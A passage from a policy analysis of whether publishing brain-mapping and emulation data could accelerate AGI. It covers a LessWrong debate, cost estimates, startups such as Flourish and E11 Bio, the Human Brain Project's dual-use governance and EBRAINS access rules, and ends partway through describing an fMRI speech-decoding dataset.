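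Another LessWrong writer was much less alarmed the same year. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the memo that supplied the earlier figures on the cost of running an emulation, estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day.

### The danger of partial success

Benson-Tilsen has little objection to a finished emulation. An emulated person would start out with human values, could increase their own intelligence, and might find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone. On Benson-Tilsen's rough scale, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of them, which is where most projects that make any progress will end up, would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the partial results before there was an emulated person to help.

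Partial emulations come first because features of the brain differ in size, depth, speed and rarity, which makes some much easier to study than others. Researchers will therefore learn to imitate some features years before the rest. Benson-Tilsen thinks it very unlikely that a scanning project would produce no data for the first 95% of the work and then everything at once.

Starting with small animals wouldn't avoid the problem. A reader argued that an emulated mouse could never turn into a superintelligence, however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen replied that while a careful team moved on to larger brains, someone else could take the mouse cortex, make a much bigger version and train that as an AI. Nobody could do this with the current fly models, because they don't learn.

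Benson-Tilsen expects AI developers to use such results and cites AI safety as a precedent, arguing that alignment researchers who worked publicly on the mechanisms of intelligence sped up AI without solving alignment. For the same reason, Benson-Tilsen now thinks the logical induction paper "probably shouldn't have been published".

Another objection is that AI companies are already making rapid progress, so a leak from neuroscience would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen answers that the case for emulation assumes the human brain can do something important that AI can't. If so, an emulation project must eventually put that ability into a computer, where others could copy it. If AI already has the ability, the leak is harmless, but there is also much less reason to build an emulation. This is a good answer to people who want emulation for the sake of AI safety. It is a weaker argument against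 releasing brain data in general, since a dataset can help doctors without containing any ability that AI lacks.

### Machine learning as a substitute for missing biology

Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a way to compensate for some of the missing measurements. Researchers would record both the structure and the activity of neurons in small animals, train a model to predict activity from structure, and apply it to mammals whose whole-brain activity nobody can record.

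Benson-Tilsen thinks this makes the result more dangerous. An emulation should be safe because it copies a human, but a trained component only has to do its job. Usefulness is easier to measure than likeness to a human, so training will tend to find something that works, whether or not it works like a human brain. The resulting system might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift as its non-human learning rules took effect. Its makers would also have shown AI developers how to combine part of a brain emulation with ordinary training.

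Lappalainen's fly networks that did their task well with a wrongly tuned motion detector are a small example of this.

A team could try to stay safe by copying only the brain's fast electrical signals and leaving out learning, but the resulting emulation couldn't form memories or new concepts. Benson-Tilsen guesses that such a "one-minute-human" would be about as useful as a modern language model, which we already have. But Benson-Tilsen also acknowledges that the argument could be wrong if an emulation without learning would be fairly easy to make and useful enough to justify the work.

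### Secrecy, and what to hold back

One well-funded project could in principle do all the work in secret and announce only the finished emulation, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a large, long project could avoid leaks. Even if no files escaped, staff would change jobs, and the news that something is possible would encourage others to try it. A team could also try to copy a brain without understanding it. That might work with a hypothetical scanner that recorded every atom, but in practice the team would first have to test its methods on small pieces of brain, and each working piece would be a partial emulation.

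Benson-Tilsen thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon and, despite the post's broader title, opposes only work that noticeably erodes "the security-through-obscurity that we currently enjoy for human brain algorithms". By that standard, the first things to withhold would be accurate models of how neurons change over hours and days, and the methods for making them.

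The post lists connectomics as a possible exception, though Benson-Tilsen believes in that exception only "a little bit". When a reader asked about a proposal to map a mouse brain for alignment research, he replied that publishing a connectome would probably make a partial emulation significantly easier to build. A commenter who appears to be Byrnes disagreed, arguing that so much about the mouse cortex is already public.

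The two also disagree about how to handle research with a small chance of doing harm. Byrnes would judge each project on its merits and accept a little risk for a large gain in safety. Benson-Tilsen doesn't trust anyone to make that judgement, because funders have repeatedly failed to foresee which safety research would speed up AI. Some of the projects may be good, but he thinks funders who can't tell which ones should support other work instead.

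Benson-Tilsen would enforce restraint through an international treaty, professional norms, and enough social stigma to make people afraid to share dangerous ideas. Byrnes thinks this is extremely unlikely. He notes that the United States once put export controls on an algorithm, but the controls failed to contain it and a court struck them down as unconstitutional. A norm among a few hundred emulation researchers seems more achievable than a worldwide ban on ideas, but it wouldn't bind a company founded to find those ideas.

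### Flourish

The post's example of such a company is Flourish, which former Amazon executive Rob Williams and neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded in 2025. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) puts its valuation at $2.5 billion. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos reportedly provided about a fifth of the $500 million round. Other investors include GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

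Flourish mainly advertises lower energy use. The company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut AI's power needs more than tenfold. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) describes the promised result as AI that draws as much power as a laptop instead of a rack of servers. To learn how to achieve this, Flourish is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, where it will study, among other things, cortical columns, which are groups of neurons that many researchers believe are important in processing information. Deutscher reports that the company expects a breakthrough within five years and plans to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then.

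Benson-Tilsen quotes a Flourish neuroscientist who wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. Energy efficiency alone would be a fairly harmless goal, although cheaper computation lets developers run more AI. Continuous learning is closer to what Benson-Tilsen fears. In Byrnes's terms, Flourish is starting with the part of the brain that he would leave until last.

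The post names another group, Astera Neuro, with a similar plan and similar funding. The two groups show that people with a lot of money want to turn brain data into AI, but not that it will work, since venture investors expect many of their companies to fail.

### E11 Bio and the price of a map

E11 Bio, which Payne launched in 2022, also wants to understand how brains are built, but it plans to publish its methods. In *Barcoding Brains*, Balwit explains that correcting the software's tracing by hand accounted for about 95% of the cost of the fruit fly map. E11 Bio hopes its barcodes will remove most of that work.

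Its technicians put genes for a set of small protein tags into harmless viruses and infect the brain with them. Each neuron takes up a random subset of the tags. The technicians then swell the tissue and wash it with a series of fluorescent antibodies, each of which sticks to one tag, so that every neuron shows its own combination of colours. If each tag is simply present or absent,

number of possible labels = 2ᵏ

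where *k* is the number of tags. Seventeen tags would give 131,072 labels, which is in line with the "more than 100,000" combinations that Balwit reports. A mouse brain has some 70 million neurons, so at around 100,000 labels each one would belong to about 700 cells. That needn't matter, because the software only has to distinguish a neuron from those tangled up with it.

If the method works, it would make brain maps far cheaper. Balwit cites an estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, that a mouse connectome would take about 15 years and $10 billion. E11 Bio aims to produce one in five years for $100 million, but it has not yet shown how much human labour the barcodes save.

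The same $100 million might buy a more worrying dataset. According to the memo, emulation mainly lacks rules for how neurons change over hours and days. To find them, a laboratory could grow a neuron in a dish, stimulate it, wait, then preserve it and measure its molecules. Each cell gives one measurement and costs perhaps $30 to $100. By the memo's estimate, a million measurements might be enough if every type of neuron follows its own simple rules, and 100 million or more if the rules depend heavily on context. Nobody has attempted this in full for even one type of neuron.

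| Dataset | Estimated cost | What Flourish's $500 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse connectome, Wellcome Trust estimate | $10 billion | A twentieth of one |
| Mouse connectome, E11 Bio's target | $100 million | Five |
| 1 million measurements of how neurons change | About $100 million | Five such datasets |
| 100 million measurements of how neurons change | $5–10 billion | 5–10% of one |

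### Whether restricting public data would slow Flourish

If the next dataset the size of MICrONS stayed private, Flourish might have to spend a fifth of its money to make its own, since IARPA's whole MICrONS programme cost about $100 million. Flourish would probably also lose a few years, because MICrONS took three years to get from recording to first release.

University laboratories and academics who want to study the brain's drives for AI safety would lose far more, since few could raise $100 million. A general restriction would therefore slow Flourish a little but strengthen its position against nearly everyone else. As a private company, Flourish has no duty to publish what it finds.

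Controlled access is a better fit because the data holder could admit universities and refuse AI companies. It would prevent a company that obeys the rules from learning what the data showed, at least until an approved user published the findings.

Restricting tools would have a bigger effect than restricting maps. Flourish can't afford a mouse connectome at the Wellcome Trust's price, but it can afford several at E11 Bio's. Someone who accepts Benson-Tilsen's argument and thinks connectomes are dangerous should therefore worry most about E11 Bio's open methods. But medical researchers also want those methods, and Payne hopes that brain maps will reveal new drug targets. If Byrnes is right about what a map contains, keeping the methods secret would give up those medical benefits for very little safety.

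It may also be too late to keep the tools from spreading. Davi Bock's laboratory captured the 21 million images used to make the fruit fly map, and he now wants to use the same fast microscopy across biology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

Benson-Tilsen argues that other work could still do harm even though Flourish exists, because a talented team elsewhere could find something that Flourish would have missed. The post makes an exception for the case where Flourish or a similar group has already worked out the dangerous algorithms but not yet turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project could then leak little that was new, and racing to finish a human emulation might be worthwhile.

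### An estimate in days

The memo's author tried to put a size on the danger, in an appendix written mostly by Claude and offered as a rough estimate. The calculation is

time gained = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × 1 year

where *F*₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience and *F*₂ is the new project's budget as a share of one year's spending on the neuroscience relevant to AI. The central guess for *F*₁ is 3%. The memo puts relevant spending at $1–2 billion a year, so $100 million is about 7% of it. That gives

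0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days = 0.8 days

The answer is 0.2 days with the memo's lowest figures (1% and 5%) and about 4 days with its highest (10% for both).

The memo labels these results as days "per year of AI timeline", which doesn't match its own explanation. If AGI is further away, neuroscience has longer to contribute, but a single payment of $100 million is also a smaller share of everything spent in the meantime. The memo points out that these two effects cancel, so a single payment brings AGI forward by 0.8 days in total, whether AGI is five or 20 years away. The gain would be 0.8 days per year only if someone spent $100 million every year.

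The 3% figure assumes that neuroscience contributes to AI steadily. The memo also considers a rare breakthrough, in which ordinary methods stall and the missing idea comes from studying the brain. If there is a 20% chance of this per decade, and it brings AGI forward by five years, the average gain is one year per decade, or 10%. The memo calls this estimate generous. The table adds Flourish's $500 million, which is five times the memo's investment and so about 35% of a year's relevant spending.

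| Investment | Steady contribution (3%) | Rare breakthrough (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.8 days | 2.6 days |
| Flourish's $500 million | 3.8 days | 13 days |

The 13 days is an average over very different outcomes. It is equivalent to a 0.7% chance that Flourish brings AGI forward by five years, and no effect otherwise.

Spending on relevant neuroscience is uncertain. The memo uses $1–2 billion for this calculation, $2–4 billion a few paragraphs earlier, and elsewhere gives $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. The central estimate of 0.8 days rises to 2.2 days if spending is $0.5 billion and falls to 0.3 days if it is $4 billion, so it stays well under a month across this range.

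The estimate also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as the average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. Under that assumption, $100 million could gain at most 26 days, even if all AI progress came from neuroscience. But Benson-Tilsen's main claim is that emulation research is unusual because it aims directly at the algorithms that make people intelligent. Flourish is even more unusual because it was founded to turn those algorithms into products. If its dollars were ten times as effective as average, a gain of 13 days would become about four months.

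The memo's estimates of the effect on AI and of the benefit are both small, so they don't settle the policy question. The memo estimates a 1% chance of a world where emulations are useful for safety and governments have agreed to pause AI. In that world, $100 million of earlier research would reduce by perhaps 0.3% the chance that the pause collapses before emulations are ready, and having them in time would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points. Bringing AGI forward by 0.8 days would cancel that out for anyone who thinks a year's delay would lower the risk by about 0.14 percentage points. Benson-Tilsen presumably thinks a year's delay would lower it by far more. The memo's figures could therefore support the post's conclusion about funding emulation, although they leave out every benefit to medicine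 and basic science.

The relevant figure for a decision about release is smaller still. If a dataset would have some of its effect on AI even if it were kept private, the marginal risk of publishing it is only the rest of the 0.8 days.

### AI's debt to neuroscience

The memo bases its 3% estimate partly on history, sorting 20 innovations in machine learning by how much they owe to the study of the brain. It rates the link "strong" if neuroscience was a direct cause, and "weak" if there was a connection but engineers or mathematicians would plausibly have had the idea anyway.

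| Influence | Innovations |
|---|---|
| Strong | Neural networks (1958), convolutional networks (1989) |
| Weak | Temporal-difference learning (1988), recurrent networks (1990), experience replay (1992), rectified linear units (2011), attention (2014) |
| None | Backpropagation (1986), LSTMs (1997), dropout (2012), word embeddings (2013), Adam (2014), generative adversarial networks (2014), batch normalisation (2015), residual connections (2015), mixture of experts (2017), transformers (2017), diffusion models (2020), scaling laws (2020), reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022) |

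The most recent strong case of influence on AI is from 1989, and nothing since 2014 shows any influence. From this, the memo estimates a contribution of 20% over the whole history, 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five.

Even the older examples of neuroscience shaping AI are doubtful. The memo cites Gershman (2024), who argues that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Convolutional networks, the usual example of brain-inspired AI, recognise images by applying one small detector, with identical weights, at every point in a picture. Real neurons have no obvious way of sharing weights like this. Temporal-difference learning trains a program on the kind of prediction error that dopamine neurons seem to signal, but the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed it in 1988 from behavioural psychology and mathematics, before Wolfram Schultz's dopamine finding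 in 1997.

A simple count of innovations understates neuroscience's contribution because it counts the idea of a neural network the same as Adam, a convenient method for adjusting a network's weights. Nearly everything else in the table builds on neural networks. But that idea has been public since the 1950s, so it has no bearing on what to release now.

The memo's other evidence is spending. Companies and governments spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development and, by the memo's higher estimate, about $2–4 billion on neuroscience relevant to computation, or around 2% as much. If neuroscience contributed a far larger share of AI progress than that, AI companies would be underinvesting in it. They might be, since companies tend to neglect research that takes decades to pay off, but the memo doubts that this explains so large a gap. Flourish's investors evidently think neuroscience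 is worth more investment, though their $500 million is less than 1% of one year's spending on AI research.

People who doubt that AI needs the brain often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Sutton. He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat systems that rely on people's ideas about how thinking works. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His argument counts against copying a particular circuit, such as a fly's motion detector, into an AI, but much less against taking a better learning algorithm from the brain, because that would be a general method and would benefit from more computing power as existing ones do.

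### Why the past may not settle it

Benson-Tilsen largely accepts this history but argues that AI developers have had little to take from emulation and neuroscience because both are hard and haven't got very far. On this view, a project that came close to a real emulation would give developers much more to use, and the past 30 years are a poor guide to what would happen then.

We would see the same history whether AI researchers had nothing more to learn from the brain or just hadn't learned it yet. The new datasets don't settle the matter either. The mouse and fly maps have been public for a few years without any clear benefit to AI, but they show wiring at one moment, and Benson-Tilsen is mainly worried about how brains learn. A stronger test would be to train a modern AI system with a learning rule taken from real neurons and compare it with the same system trained in the usual way. If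 such rules started to produce better systems, the past would be a poor guide to how much brain research could advance AI.

A reader can accept much of both arguments. The memo estimates how much a typical project would speed up AI on average, counting all the projects that fail, while Benson-Tilsen considers what would happen if one succeeded. Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, which he describes as optimistic. If most projects stall well before that point, the average effect can be tiny even though success would be dangerous.

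Some readers of the post doubt that successful brain emulation would help AI developers so much. One noted that researchers can already see every activation inside a language model, yet still have no theory of intelligence. A complete recording of a brain might be just as hard to interpret. This is a good reason to expect slow progress from data alone, but it doesn't rule out that someone could enlarge and train a copied cortex without understanding it.

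### Short forecasts and the dissent

Benson-Tilsen and the memo's author also disagree about when AGI will arrive. In an exchange with the commenter who appears to be Byrnes, Benson-Tilsen said AGI was more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and acknowledged that hardly anyone agrees. The memo's author expects it within five to ten years.

Several forecasters now expect it even sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at almost every task before 2028. The AI researcher Ege Erdil disagreed in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published later that month. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence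 explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

If the AI Futures Project is right, brain research will have little effect on when AGI arrives. Flourish's five-year target falls in 2031, which would be too late to matter, as would a mouse connectome on E11 Bio's schedule and emulations, which the memo predicts only after AGI. Withholding brain data would then hinder science and barely delay AGI. But advanced AI could get more out of existing data than people can. A public recording that looks harmless today might let an AI doing research in 2028 discover a learning rule, though an AI that good would have plenty of other ways to improve itself.

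If AGI arrives when Erdil expects, Flourish would have time for more than one attempt, and E11 Bio's methods could become routine before then. That would make Benson-Tilsen's argument much stronger. The memo's estimate for a single investment would still be 0.8 days, but investing $100 million every year until 2040 would bring AGI forward by about 11 days.

A long pause in AI development would matter more than any of these dates. According to the memo, emulations would be of much use only during such a pause, because AI would otherwise outcompete them. One reader of the post called emulation the safest thing to fund once governments had banned AGI research. Benson-Tilsen replied that emulation research is AGI research and would weaken the ban. Governments could enforce a ban by watching large data centres, but a neuroscience laboratory that found a much better learning algorithm might need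 very little computing power to test it.

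## The Human Brain Project's policy on military and other dual use

The Human Brain Project was the European Union's biggest neuroscience project. It ran from 2013 to 2023 with about €400 million of EU money. More than 500 scientists and engineers in some 20 countries gathered brain data, built computational brain models and developed brain-inspired computers and robots. The EU funded only research with "an exclusive focus on civil applications". But the project was committed to open science, so an army or an intelligence agency could download much of what it published.

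### Civilian research, open results

The EU's rule applied to the purpose of the research, not to what other people did with the results. *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* (Ulnicane, 2020) explains that military organisations could take part, and scientists could develop technology useful to soldiers, as long as the research itself had a clear civilian focus. In the mid-1990s the European Commission had already recognised that half the projects in its civilian research programmes had a strong dual-use side.

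Ulnicane co-chaired the project's working group on dual use. She contrasts the EU's approach with that of the United States, where the military research agency DARPA helped fund the BRAIN Initiative and IARPA paid for MICrONS.

The Commission took its definition of dual use from export controls, which cover goods, software and technology that normally have civilian uses but might also have military ones. Ulnicane thinks this definition suits basic research badly, because scientists who are years away from any product will conclude that dual use doesn't concern them.

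### Four domains of concern

The project's ethics team started work on a broader approach in 2015 and published it on 21 December 2018 as an "Opinion", a formal position paper with recommendations. The Opinion replaces the division between civilian and military uses with four domains in which brain research might do harm: political, security, intelligence and military.

Members of the team had set out the reasons earlier that year in *The Limits of Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Governments now use soldiers for security at home, and military funders' contributions to a technology are hard to separate from those of ordinary universities. A ban on military intentions also can't stop someone from later using harmless research for hostile purposes. The table gives some of the article's examples.

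| Domain | Research or technology | Possible harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Brain scans that predict whether someone is liberal or conservative; electrical stimulation that weakens bias against outsiders | Shaping attitudes to a minority, or managing protests |
| Security | Calmatives, which are drugs that incapacitate people by acting on the nervous system | Use by police against crowds |
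| Intelligence | Scans meant to detect lies or recognise memories; a helmet that measures blood oxygen in the brain with infrared light | Interrogation and surveillance |
| Military | Implants that let a paralysed person move an artificial limb by thought | One soldier controlling several distant robots |

Only the last row is clearly military, so someone who asked only about military use could miss calmatives. Many of the hostages rescued from a Russian theatre in 2002 died of an overdose of one such drug, fentanyl, and the international ban on chemical weapons makes an exception for law enforcement that might cover calmatives.

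The other examples are less certain. In lie-detection studies, researchers usually tell volunteers when to lie, so the results reveal little about a frightened suspect or a guilty one trying to beat the test. Researchers who use electrical stimulation don't know whether the effect comes from the brain region they are targeting.

Few of the examples depend on the kind of data and models that the Human Brain Project released. Calmatives come mainly from pharmacology, and brain implants need surgery and specialised hardware. The example most closely related to those data and models is the article's prediction that large brain-mapping projects will lead to better computer chips and algorithms, which could recognise faces in video or help weapons choose targets. The MICrONS programme sought such gains in machine learning, but there is little public evidence so far that it achieved them.

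*Opinion on 'Responsible Dual Use'*, by Aicardi, Bitsch and colleagues, defines "dual use research of concern" as brain research or brain-inspired computing, for use in the four domains, that could threaten people's peace, health, safety, security or well-being, or whose researchers have shown no "responsible regard" for such uses. The same experiment could therefore be of concern in one laboratory but not in another, depending on whether the researchers had shown that regard.

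That makes sense for a policy meant to change how scientists work, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to publish a file. The Opinion sets no level of risk above which a laboratory should hold something back, and Ulnicane accepts that people will disagree about which research is of concern. The definition covers brain-inspired computing only for use in the four domains, so it excludes Benson-Tilsen's worry that brain research will speed up AI in general.

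### Open science and the recommendations

According to Research Professional News, the ethics team acknowledged that open science makes it hard to manage responsibly how people use brain research. The team worried about smaller groups as well as states, and recommended stronger oversight of military and intelligence uses.

Ulnicane lists the main recommendations. The project should assess its own research for dual-use concerns, make sure people use its data and services responsibly, consider what conditions to set for partners that take military money, and teach its scientists about misuse. The EU should consider more than researchers' intentions, pay for studies of dual use, and set up an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with political, security, intelligence or military potential. Universities should teach neuroscientists about ethics, and research institutions and companies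 should regulate themselves.

Her recommendations do not include withholding data or models. The closest is the one on responsible use of data and services, which the project could apply much more easily to its own computers than to files it had already released.

### Asking the public

The team sought Europeans' views before finishing the Opinion. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use* describes a consultation of 2,289 people. Between September and December 2017, 2,048 of them answered an online survey after texts and a video introduced them to the research and its dilemmas. The other 241 attended day-long workshops in November 2017 and March 2018. The Board says the consultation covered 12 countries, but its lists name only 11.

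Workshop participants received information in advance and discussed the issues with trained facilitators. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizen workshops* adds that they discussed one another's concerns as well as the general principles. Both groups considered three examples of how people might apply such research. The workshops produced recommendations and specified who should carry them out.

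Support for neuroscience and concern about its uses in the four domains were both widespread. The most common worries were surveillance, privacy and hacking; AI; and social and political control. Most of these worries involve things that civilian authorities and companies could do, which supports the team's decision to look beyond the military. The Board's summary gives no percentages, and people who choose to answer a survey about brain research may not be typical.

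The participants wanted international regulation, ethical guidelines and a permanent body to monitor and enforce them. They also wanted openness about research and its results. This doesn't necessarily mean they supported open release, since a laboratory can tell the public what it is doing without letting everyone reuse its files.

The Board told scientists that taking these concerns seriously could keep them from growing into opposition to the project, so adopting rules and guidelines could "serve as self-preservation". However, a project could protect itself equally well by only appearing responsible.

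### Workshops and a working group

The ethics team also took a draft of the Opinion to the laboratories most likely to face these problems. *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* (Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles, 2023) describes two workshops, in 2017 and 2018, each with about 20 participants. The team worked mainly with PhD students and early-career scientists, because they do most of the laboratory work, and kept the discussions confidential so that people could speak freely.

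The scientists suggested using stories like science fiction. With the ethics team, they wrote scenarios close enough to their own research to be uncomfortable but not about any particular project. In *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues (2023) mention one theme, the security of supercomputers that outsiders can use. They found that many of the scientists already knew and worried about such risks.

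After the workshops, the participating laboratories changed how they reported the possible effects of their work. Participants also recommended that each laboratory discuss its ethical concerns once a year. But the workshops took a lot of preparation, and the team could not run them for all of the project's 100 or more laboratories.

In December 2018 the project set up a permanent working group with members from every part of the project. The Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies* describes the group as a direct result of the Opinion and says its job was to evaluate the project's research and spread the recommendations to governments and research associations. The group met online every two months, usually for an hour and with about 15 people. Most were "ethics rapporteurs", scientists or managers who wrote a one-page summary each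 year of the ethical problems in their part of the project and then discussed it with the project's independent ethics advisers.

Ulnicane and colleagues report that useful answers were hard to get. Some rapporteurs surveyed their colleagues, who tended to assume that dual use meant military use and replied that they had none. Others said misuse was very unlikely, or that anything can be misused and little can be done about it. Some may have feared that admitting a risk would harm their research. The group refused requests for a checklist because it wanted scientists to keep discussing the risks as their work developed. This approach probably led to better discussion than the one-line answers on the NeurIPS checklist, but it gave outsiders no fixed test for checking a decision.

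### EBRAINS and its terms

EBRAINS is the online platform that the project built to keep its data, models and computing services available. In February 2026 it had 16,000 registered users, 1,128 datasets and 258 software tools, according to the European Open Science Cloud (EOSC, 2026).

EBRAINS's general terms (EBRAINS, 2020) limit use of its infrastructure and services to civil applications, and its access policy (EBRAINS, 2022) states that "military research is excluded". Both documents keep the civilian-military division that the Opinion had proposed replacing. Access is open to government agencies and companies, so police researchers or a political consultancy could qualify. General clauses against unethical activities and in favour of human rights and dignity might exclude a surveillance project, but EBRAINS would have to decide case by case.

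The restrictions also differ from one kind of material to another.

| Material | How people get it | Limit on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Animal data, and human data that are combined or from people who have died | Download without an account | General terms apply, but each dataset also has its own licence |
| Other human data | Account and acceptance of the terms; a further agreement for potentially identifiable data | General terms only; the further agreement has no clause on it |
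| Neurorobotics Platform, software for connecting brain models to robots | Open-source download | None; the website has a disclaimer |
| Brain-inspired ("neuromorphic") computers | Account, user agreement and local controls | The user agreement forbids it |

Under the general terms, users must follow the licence attached to each dataset, model or program. A university could download a mouse dataset under an open licence and give a copy to a weapons laboratory that has never visited EBRAINS or accepted its terms. The licence would allow the laboratory's use of the data.

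The agreement for human data is much stricter about copies. EBRAINS (2020) forbids users to share the data outside their institution or try to identify the people it came from, and requires them to destroy it when their project ends. These conditions protect privacy, and would also make it harder for the data to reach a military laboratory through a third party.

EBRAINS seems to be moving towards more openness. Its intellectual property policy (EBRAINS, 2026), approved in June but still marked as a draft, makes open licences the default wherever law and contracts allow. It discourages restrictions on commercial use and encourages commercial development. It leaves access, ethics and enforcement to separate documents, so the older rules on military use may change too.

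### Enforcement

EBRAINS checks new users through their institutional email addresses, and a committee reviews those from institutions that are not on a trusted list. EBRAINS can also monitor accounts and ask users to prove that they are complying with its rules. Penalties for breaking the rules range from a formal warning to a permanent ban.

EBRAINS can use these powers only on people it can identify. It can't suspend someone who downloaded a mouse dataset without an account. Even for registered users, EBRAINS promises ethical monitoring only "as far as possible" in the terms of its data platform. The policies don't mention EBRAINS punishing any user for military research, but that isn't strong evidence of lax enforcement, because policies rarely describe individual cases.

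EBRAINS has more control over its computers, because users must keep coming back for access. Users of the neuromorphic machines sign an agreement not to use them for "dual use of concern", according to *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP* (Guerrero, 2023), a survey of the problems that each part of the project had identified. The supercomputing centres also have usage agreements, and generally ask experts to review a project before granting it time.

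The project's British partner sold or lent circuit boards for SpiNNaker, one of the neuromorphic systems, under a strict academic licence. But the UK research council that funded the boards' development did not require this licence, so the makers are not obliged to keep the restriction on future sales.

### Whether the policy changed any release

The Neurorobotics Platform is the clearest test of the policy, because its developers identified a possible military use and wanted to address it. Guerrero reports that they had released the software under the GNU General Public License, which does not let them restrict military use. They added a disclaimer to the website and documentation, and suggested a risk-benefit analysis and a policy on the conflict between open science and preventing misuse.

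The platform's developers could have considered a different licence before the first release, though this might have been impossible if the platform included other people's code under the same terms. They would also have had to lose some of the benefits of open software. In any case, a disclaimer does not stop anyone who wants to use the platform for a weapon.

Guerrero records no dataset or model that the project withheld or altered because of dual-use concerns. The measures in the overview are disclaimers, agreements and further discussion. The scientists who studied the brain networks behind cognition and consciousness noted that nobody would track who used their public data and models, but they thought misuse very unlikely. Another group, working on brain-inspired learning and robotics, considered many of its tasks too basic to raise clear ethical problems.

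They may have been right. Guerrero knows of no non-civilian use of the neuromorphic systems' simulated networks, and a military laboratory that wants to simulate a robot has other software to choose from. The marginal risk of these releases could therefore be low. But the overview doesn't describe anyone estimating that risk, or considering withholding something and deciding not to. It also can't show whether the confidential workshops led someone to quietly drop an idea.

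### How the participants judge it

Most published assessments come from people who worked on the policy, and they disagree about how much it achieved. In 2020 Ulnicane wrote that the Human Brain Project was the only one of the world's main brain projects building dedicated structures to deal with dual use. She quotes outside experts who called one of the project's webinars "a first promising step". The Human Brain Project's *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023) includes dual use among the ethics activities that became part of the project's normal work.

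Aicardi and colleagues are more cautious in looking back on the Foresight Lab. They think they raised awareness among some researchers, but say that studying possible futures needs a way to influence what scientists work on. They argue that this requires involving ethics researchers early and giving them accepted roles alongside a project's governing bodies.

Guerrero's overview contains the harshest comments. The ethics team reported a tendency to add social questions "as an afterthought", and a risk that people would see its work on dual use as "ethics washing", a show of concern that changes nothing. It also warned that there were hardly any resources to continue the work at EBRAINS once the project ended.

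Human Brain Project (2023), a catalogue of the ethics team's publications, puts spending on the social sciences and humanities at about 5% of the budget, which would be some €20 million of the EU's contribution, so a lack of money wasn't the main problem while the project was running. The team intended to follow each Opinion with an action plan, but the catalogue lists one only for data protection. The project also left behind *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, an online training tool with a quiz. It may help scientists notice a risk, but they would still need someone with the authority to act on it.

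### Responsibility after release

The bioethicist Williams-Jones argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that debates about dual use pay too much attention to what researchers meant to do. Responsibility is spread among researchers, institutions, funders and governments, and none of them controls what happens to knowledge once it spreads. Williams-Jones would ask who can notice a risk, and whether they are able and willing to act on it. Greater risks would justify stronger controls. But accusing scientists of recklessness tends to make them keep quiet, which would defeat the purpose of a group like the one Ulnicane co-chaired.

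The EU's ethics advisers hold a similar view. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) reports that in September they said governments should look beyond individual devices and the privacy of brain data, because developers can combine and reuse the data to build AI for quite different purposes.

The Human Brain Project was better at noticing risks than at acting on them, by Williams-Jones's test. The robotics developers saw the problem but had already given up the power to restrict their software. EBRAINS still decides who may use its computers and which new files to release, but it inherited little money to pay advisers. The EU could have made funding conditional on a risk assessment before developers chose a licence, while they could still change the terms of release.

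## Recordings of human brains and models trained on them

EBRAINS controls access to most recordings of living people to protect the volunteers' privacy. But developers use such recordings to train models that decode what a person is hearing or predict how people will respond to a film, so publishing the recordings affects the public as well as the volunteers.

### Cephalonauts One

In October 2026 Karavela, a French company, released brain scans of three people listening to podcasts. Bertrand Thirion, a computer scientist, founded the company in 2025 with a former PhD student to model the brain using AI (Université Paris-Saclay, *Bertrand Thirion*).

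*Cephalonauts One* (Collas, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2026) describes its volunteers as healthy native French speakers aged 31 to 51. Each received €80 per session for 24 fMRI sessions and heard about 30 hours of a radio programme in which ordinary people tell true stories from their lives. The scanner captured the whole brain every 0.52 seconds. After each 15-minute run, the volunteer answered three multiple-choice questions about the story.

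Thirty hours from one person is nearly twice the previous record for fMRI with natural speech, which was 16 hours. Narratives, a well-known dataset of 345 people, has at most two hours from each. Karavela wanted this much because speech decoders work best when trained on many hours of recordings from one person.

To build a decoder, Collas and colleagues used existing AI models to turn each ten-second stretch of audio, and the last 20 words spoken, into a list of numbers **y** that represents the sound and meaning. A small network then learned to predict that list from the scan taken 2.5 seconds later, since blood flow lags behind the activity of neurons. For testing, the researchers held out whole sessions. They compared each prediction **p** with about 2,000 stretches of audio from the same session, using

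similarity = (**p** · **y**) / (|**p**| |**y**|)

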